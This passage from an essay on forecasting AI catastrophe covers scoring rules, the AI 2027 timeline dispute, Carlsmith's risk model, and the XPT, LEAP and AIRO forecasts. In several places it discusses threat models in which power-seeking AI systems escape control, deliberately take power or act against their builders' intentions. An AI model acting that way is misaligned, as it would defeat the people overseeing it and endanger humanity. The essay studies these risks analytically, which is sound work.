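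Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The best interview question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. McCaslin and colleagues calculated that its answer would be worth 6.3% as much to the superforecasters as knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. But the sample was only eight people, who had to make difficult judgments quickly.

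Conditional forecasts also have to be consistent with the forecaster's current estimate. In the example, 10% of 5.5% plus 90% of 0.5% gives 1%, which is her current estimate. If it didn't, at least one of her numbers would be wrong.

Molly Hickman's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor includes an example with inconsistent probabilities. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the skeptic might raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the skeptic's initial estimate should be at least ten times higher. The error somewhat supports Hickman's case for numbers, because nobody could have caught it if she had written that the skeptic would become "much more worried".

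### The AI 2027 model

A public dispute in 2025 shows what outsiders can do with a published model. That April, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might rapidly become superhuman, with a timeline model that estimated when AI would become better than human programmers. The model forecasts dates, not the probability of catastrophe, but it raises the same questions about guesswork and openness.

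Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, explained on the AXRP podcast why it is specific (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out a detailed hypothesis is valuable even if that hypothesis is unlikely.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the model's assumptions at length. The pseudonymous author's main target was a growth curve for the length of the tasks AI can complete. Under ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. The curve that titotal attacked is "superexponential", which means that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. A forecaster who chooses such a curve has therefore assumed a good part of the conclusion.

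A reader of the scenario might never have noticed this, but the model's code was public. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had already distrusted the curve and set the curve's probability to almost zero in the code to see what would happen. The author still missed much of what titotal found, including how strange the curve was. Publishing an assumption therefore helps only if someone has the time and skill to examine it.

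Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, and agreed with some of its points. He also released an updated model, which titotal thought addressed some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo promised titotal a $500 bounty and said they would fix most of the mistakes. They still thought superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they didn't expect the critique to change their median date much, but one of them later added that the corrections might move it significantly.

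### What the premises leave out

A model exposes only the assumptions that its author turns into premises. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risks. A general sense of how fragile the world is may therefore influence all their forecasts. It could slightly raise every value in a doom model without appearing as a premise.

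The two groups in the institute's debate had similar differences in outlook. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the idea that a more intelligent species often drives less intelligent ones to extinction. The skeptics also doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps help much in predicting the future. Someone with that doubt might find each of Carlsmith's premises plausible and still not trust his final estimate.

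A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the worried group relied on long arguments because it was predicting a break with the past, while skeptics could point to the historical record. Another replied that this may explain the long arguments but doesn't make them more reliable. A third noted that the worried group's summary of its own position started from the claim that *survival* requires many things to go right, and that the skeptics' summary of that position left this claim out.

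Carlsmith's early reviewers also found gaps in his model that they had to describe in words, because they couldn't have expressed them by changing his numbers. Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between safe and dangerous AI systems. An anonymous reviewer thought the report neglected the connection between people misusing AI and AI escaping control.

The best remedy is to compare models with different structures, preferably built by people who disagree. Carlsmith rewrote his argument in a positive form, which gives probabilities for the ways things could go well. Because he deliberately kept the numbers in the two versions consistent, the positive one had to imply about a 95% chance of avoiding his scenario. An optimist who built a model from scratch might have included safeguards that never occurred to Carlsmith.

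Reviewers with different views can also find ambiguous premises. One superforecaster gave two sets of values because Carlsmith's phrase "strategic awareness" could mean two things. Other reviewers may have chosen one meaning without saying so, and nobody could tell which from their percentages.

### Lost caveats and borrowed numbers

Numbers are easy to quote without their caveats. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project had to correct news reports about its forecasts. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, its members explained that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. They had published probabilities for a range of dates, but had put a single year in the title of their scenario, *AI 2027*.

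Ranges help with this problem if authors put them where people will quote them. Carlsmith gives his estimate of "~5%" in the abstract, but the range of about 1% to 40% from his low-end and high-end values is in a footnote, which few journalists will read in a long philosophical report. An abstract that said "about 5%, but between 1% and 40% on other plausible values" would have been harder to misquote. A table like the one above, which changes one premise at a time, also shows readers which assumption to argue about, though it is too long for a headline.

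Published numbers can also influence the people who are supposed to check them. Of the 11 early reviewers who gave a value for Carlsmith's second premise, four chose 80%, the number in his report. Leopold Aschenbrenner repeated three of Carlsmith's values in a row. The reviewers may simply have agreed with him or favored a round number. But only one of the 21 superforecasters chose 80% for that premise in the first round, so his value may have anchored the early reviewers.

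Ranges and sensitivity tables wouldn't prevent anchoring, since they give reviewers even more numbers to start from. Authors could instead send reviewers the premises and arguments without values, and reveal their own values only after the reviewers have answered. The superforecasters' very different answers to the last three premises suggest that confident reviewers can resist an anchor, but we can't tell from the review how much lower their estimates would have been without one.

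### If few people change their minds

Critics can fairly ask what this openness achieves, since few people changed their minds in the XPT. The tournament may have been a weak test, because one participant later complained that their group had barely argued. But the longer debate between skeptics and people worried about AI also produced hardly any agreement.

People in other fields don't often give up their theories in such exercises. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory worked and when their opponent's did, which is useful even if neither switched sides.

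Explicit numbers may be most useful to undecided people. They can see that Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mainly about whether society could recover from a dangerous release, and can look for evidence on that question even if neither side changes its mind.

Carlsmith said that the superforecasters' review had changed his view somewhat, but not much. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. But he reasoned that if higher estimates would have made him more worried, their lower ones had to make him at least a little less worried. He didn't say how much he had lowered his own estimate.

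## Can anyone check whether the estimates are right?

We can judge weather forecasters by comparing their predictions with the actual weather. To judge forecasts of AI catastrophe the same way, we would need a formula for grading probabilities and enough outcomes to grade them against. We have good formulas but few outcomes, so researchers look for related questions they can answer sooner.

### Scoring rules

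One outcome rarely proves a forecast wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, she may still have judged the odds correctly. A scoring rule is a formula for grading each forecast against what happened, so people can compare forecasters' average grades over many questions.

Some scoring formulas reward dishonesty, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with the example of a fair die. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to what happened. She knows the chance of a six is 1 in 6, or about 17%. If she says so, her score will average 0.72. If she says 5%, it will average 0.80, because five times out of six the die shows another number and she gets 0.95.

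A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, is proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows the average scores for three forecasts of rolling a six.

| Forecast | Probability given to what happened (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
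|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | −0.54 |
| 17% | 0.72 | 0.139 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | −0.50 |

Neither rule helps with human extinction, because nobody would be left to work out the scores. For the same reason, we can't use the method Harford credits to Philip Tetlock, who dealt with vague experts by making them name a measurable outcome and a deadline, and then waiting.

If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who put the risk at 10% would get a logarithmic score of −0.105, and one who put it at 0.38% would get a better score, −0.004. But the lower estimate would score better in every future in which anyone is alive to compare them. A forecaster who cared only about her score should therefore say 0% whatever she believed, so even a proper scoring rule would no longer reward honesty. Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecaster was right. The first gave it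 a 90% chance and the second 99.6%, so it would multiply the odds in the second's favor by only 1.1.

People could score forecasts of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, or perhaps of a permanent loss of control that left people alive. But the scores would come too late to help anyone deciding what to do now.

### Forecasters F and G

We could instead trust people who have done well on other questions. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object that a good record can't show whether someone overestimates the chance of rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict two different sets of events, each with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows and reports every true probability. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

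F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each of them would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, they would each need about a trillion. F and G differ only on the 1% of events that are less than 1% likely, and even there their scores differ very little. If G's lowest forecast is e, F's average advantage per event is on the order of e² with the logarithmic score and e³ with the Brier score. Individual scores vary far more than this by luck. The number of forecasts needed to distinguish F's advantage from luck therefore grows as 1/e⁴ with the logarithmic score and 1/e⁶ with the Brier score, which gives a hundred million and a trillion when e is 0.01.

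These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. F may have bad luck on events with a probability near 50% while G has good luck on others, which can easily hide F's small advantage. If they answered the same questions, they would give identical forecasts on 99% of them and get identical scores on those, so luck on those questions would cancel out.

The following rough calculation for shared questions is new here and doesn't come from their essay. Let p be an event's true probability and D the amount by which F beats G on it. When p is at least e, D is zero. When p is below e, D under the logarithmic score is ln(p/e) if the event happens, which is negative, and about e − p if it doesn't. Averaging over all the events gives

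mean of D ≈ ∫₀ᵉ [p ln(p/e) + e − p] dp = e²/4

variance of D ≈ ∫₀ᵉ p [ln(p/e)]² dp = e²/4

After N questions, F's expected lead is N times the mean, and luck typically moves it up or down by the square root of N times the variance. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead must be z = 1.645 times as large as that typical movement. This requires

N = z² × variance / mean² = 4z²/e²

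With the Brier score, the mean is about e³/3 and the variance about e⁴/3, so N = 3z²/e². When e is 0.01, the two formulas give about 108,000 and 81,000 questions. Both figures are crude because they assume that luck follows a bell curve. In 100,000 questions, only about five of the events with a probability below 1% would happen, which is too few for a bell curve to be a good approximation.

About 100,000 questions is a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's lower figure, but still far more than any tournament includes. The XPT had 172 questions, and only 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025.

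However, 99% of the questions in this calculation are uninformative. Researchers would need about 1,000 questions if they asked only about events on which F and G disagree, and fewer to detect a larger error. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% and another who says one in a million. Suppose the first forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened (0.99 to the power of 300), so we would have good reason to think her forecasts were too high.

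Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call a systematic overestimate of such risks "simply empirically undetectable". But to detect one, researchers would have to find hundreds of unrelated rare events. The missing reference class also remains a problem, because someone could estimate the probabilities of 300 rare floods and epidemics perfectly and still be badly wrong about AI.

### Does the logarithmic score inflate forecasts?

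A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. Overestimating a rare event lowers the score very little. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should therefore report the higher end of it.

The penalties are lopsided. A forecaster who lowers her estimate from 1% to 0.1% gains 0.009 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 2.3 if it does, but she expects the loss much less often. The expected gain and loss are equal when the event has a probability of about 0.4%, so someone who thinks it less likely than that should expect a better score from saying 0.1% than 1%. A proper scoring rule has to penalize a rare mistake heavily, because otherwise forecasters could ignore small risks and lose almost no points.

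A wide range doesn't change this. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Her best report under the logarithmic score is the average, 5.05%, not 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that such rules elicit the average, while the median may be closer to what we mean by a true belief. The average can be far above the median when a few of the possible values are very high. But if the forecaster wants to know the chance that the event happens, the average is the right answer, as in the discussion of *'Dissolving' AI Risk*.

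Contest rules may distort forecasts more than the logarithm does. Metaculus doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1% on yes-or-no questions, so a user who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance has to overstate it a thousandfold, much as G does. Makers of forecasting bots use similar limits, and *AI forecasting in 2026* lists capping as a worthwhile adjustment.

Prizes for the top few places can also encourage forecasters to gamble. Sempere and Lawsen argue in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Metaculus tournaments gave forecasters a reason to report probabilities higher or lower than they believed, to improve their chance of a prize. Metaculus says the prize formula it introduced in March 2024 effectively solves this problem for the top quarter of forecasters when a tournament has enough independent questions.

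None of this explains the XPT's forecasts for 2100, because its organizers didn't use the logarithmic score for them. Several superforecasters also put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, which they would have been unlikely to do if they feared an infinite penalty.

### Predicting other forecasters

For distant questions, the XPT's organizers used reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts. The idea is that if forecasters expect the others to work hard and report what they find, the best way to predict those forecasts is to look for the truth themselves.

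In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to predict things like COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices on June 30. They offered one group $100 bonuses for the best Brier scores and another group the same bonuses for coming closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. They told a third group that nobody would score its forecasts.

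Rewarding people for matching the panel worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. The median errors in those two groups were 0.52 and 0.53 standard deviations below the unscored group's average error, compared with 0.34 below for the unscored group's median. On a second measure, based on each person's whole range of forecasts, the group rewarded for accuracy with Brier scores did slightly better. Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of about a dozen top forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. They report that the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight, although nobody can rerun the pandemic without a policy to measure its true effect.

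The superforecasters in the first experiment were a good target because they were more accurate than the people trying to match them. With AI extinction, nobody knows whether the target is close to the truth. If all the forecasters share a mistake, the best scores will go to those whose estimates most closely reflect it.

Karger and colleagues illustrate another weakness with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They would win if they all did careful research and answered 500 million, but also if they all did a quick search and answered 100 million, or did nothing and answered zero. Bob and Charlie would have to work hard if they knew that one of the three always does and believed that careful research would lead everyone to the same answer.

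Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this about AI, because the evidence is so limited that more work may not bring people any closer to agreement. They add that future forecasters can start from the XPT's published medians and adjust them slightly. The new estimates might then converge without anyone having learned more about AI.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. If an employee of an AI company has seen an unreleased model do something alarming, she can expect to score better by leaving it out of her forecast, unless she expects the other forecasters to know about it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But the chances of finding a company secret aren't independent, because whatever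 hides it from one outsider is likely to hide it from the rest.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring to supplement ordinary scores. They accept that its benefits may be modest and extend only one to five years ahead, but think even this could save an enormous number of lives.

### The XPT's first results

Researchers can score some of the XPT's short-range forecasts in the ordinary way. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the 38 short-range questions with known answers, on subjects including AI, climate technology and weapons. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave in 2022 to results that AI later achieved.

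| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave higher probabilities to all four results, but the questions aren't independent. AI improved faster than expected in general, so anyone who missed this would probably have been wrong on all four, and together the results may be only slightly stronger evidence than one result alone. The Olympiad result, which separates the groups most, multiplies by less than 4 the odds that the experts understand AI progress better. If the questions were independent, the four results together would multiply those odds by about 65.

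The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Both groups did much better than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On these questions, a forecaster can do well by habitually expecting little change. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warns that although this habit helps with next year's events,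 it may mislead people about distant ones.

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on short-range questions was correlated with their views about long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, so neither the worried nor the skeptical participants can claim that the best short-range forecasters agree with them. But with only 38 questions, the institute could easily have missed a weak relationship.

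Forecasts of AI progress since then have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most median forecasts for that year were fairly close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 40% and the best result was 40.7%. But they underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics) by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one.

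### Wrong about mathematics, right about extinction?

Forecasting extinction requires judging both how capable AI will become and what happens afterwards. The Olympiad result mainly bears on the first, so the 2.3% that forecasters gave a gold doesn't show that their 0.38% for extinction is also far too low. When the XPT superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, more than four times the 0.225% they gave in the same survey without the assumption. Their expectations about AI progress therefore clearly matter. Even so, 1% is only a third of the 3% that the AI experts gave without assuming AGI.

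The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report expected more capable AI than he did, but were less worried, mainly because they thought people would contain it. An AI's success on Olympiad problems is very little evidence about whether people would contain it.

Still, the two kinds of error could share a cause. Someone who assumes the world changes slowly may underestimate both how fast AI improves and how quickly a dangerous system could get beyond its overseers' control. Faster progress also leaves less time to prepare, which is why LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe several times higher if AI advances rapidly. The superforecasters' 1% covered AGI arriving at any time up to 2070, and they might have given a higher figure for AGI arriving in 2028.

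### Smaller disasters

Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. For an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, LEAP's median forecasts were 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

We will learn something before 2050. If such an event happens, both groups think there is a 25% chance that it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of about 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

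These two forecasts are so close that the result will barely help us choose between the groups. If the event happens by 2050, it will multiply the odds in the superforecasters' favor by about 1.1 (70% divided by 62%). It would be stronger evidence against the public's forecast, which had a median of 35%. But the two groups disagree much more about disasters that kill a large share of humanity, and the smaller event can't show which is right about those.

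*Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts about 24 types of risk, offers an earlier test. The experts thought 18 of these risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if society carries on as usual. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. They surely aren't independent, so the implied figure could be much lower. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The last criterion is harder to check than a death count because people could keep disagreeing about whether an intangible impact was large enough.

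Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of economic effects and AI milestones, because a record of success on such questions is evidence that a forecaster will do well on similar ones. But they warn that making a question easy to settle can make it less important. For example, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought policymakers would learn very little from such a result.

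### Forecasts by AI

Harford's "Automatic AI Risks Outlook" is actually called the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes how AIRO collects probabilities of various disasters from four leading AI models and reports the median. At its launch in September, its estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Harford's figure for 2050 was under 5%, possibly because AIRO makes new forecasts every week.

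The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The median, 6%, is three times what LEAP's experts gave for a similar question a few months earlier. An AI model had matched superforecasters in July on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test, but we can't use that test to choose between 2% and 6%.

AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, including human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their builders' intentions. Harm can reach each level of severity through deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. For example, one level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. A purely financial disaster could therefore confirm a forecast that some readers might take to be about deaths.

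Weekly forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) provide less evidence than their number suggests. If AIRO makes 52 forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030, a single outcome will settle all of them. The models that make the forecasts also aren't independent of human opinion. According to AIRO, each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers, so it may find the published medians of the XPT and LEAP.

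But AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so it is more practical to test them on rare events. Alexander describes how the institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can replay a game from the same position many times and count how often each outcome occurs. They could also use replays to find events that happen in one game out of 10,000, then check whether an AI forecaster gives them a probability of 0.01% or, like G, 1%. This would provide enough questions for the test, though a forecaster that is accurate about Freeciv may be less accurate about the real world.

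### From smaller harms to extinction

Harford suggests that we might learn about larger risks from smaller losses. Astronomers reason this way about asteroids, and we can do something similar for AI with the superforecasters' estimates. They gave a 70% chance to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 0.88% chance to one that kills a tenth of humanity. If a single smooth curve connected the two, events would become about half as frequent with each tenfold increase in deaths. Researchers could then check whether accidents with 500 deaths are about half as common as accidents with 50. This is only a rough illustration, because the smaller event could qualify through damage alone.

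But there may be no such curve. Forecasters mostly expect the smaller events to come from software errors and cyberattacks, while Carlsmith's scenario involves AI systems that deliberately take power. Even a thousand software errors and cyberattacks might be almost no evidence about the chance of a deliberate takeover. If Soares is right that the most dangerous systems would give little warning, a forecaster could predict small harms very accurately and still misjudge the risk of catastrophe.

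Incidents in which AI systems seek power and people stop them would be more informative. Carlsmith thought that if power-seeking AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, there was a 40% chance that humanity would permanently lose power, while the superforecasters who reviewed his report said 5%. Suppose, for simplicity, that these figures applied separately to each incident of that size. If people contained three in a row, the odds that the superforecasters' figure was right rather than Carlsmith's would rise by a factor of about four (0.95³ divided by 0.6³). Smaller incidents would count for less, since both sides expect people to contain those.
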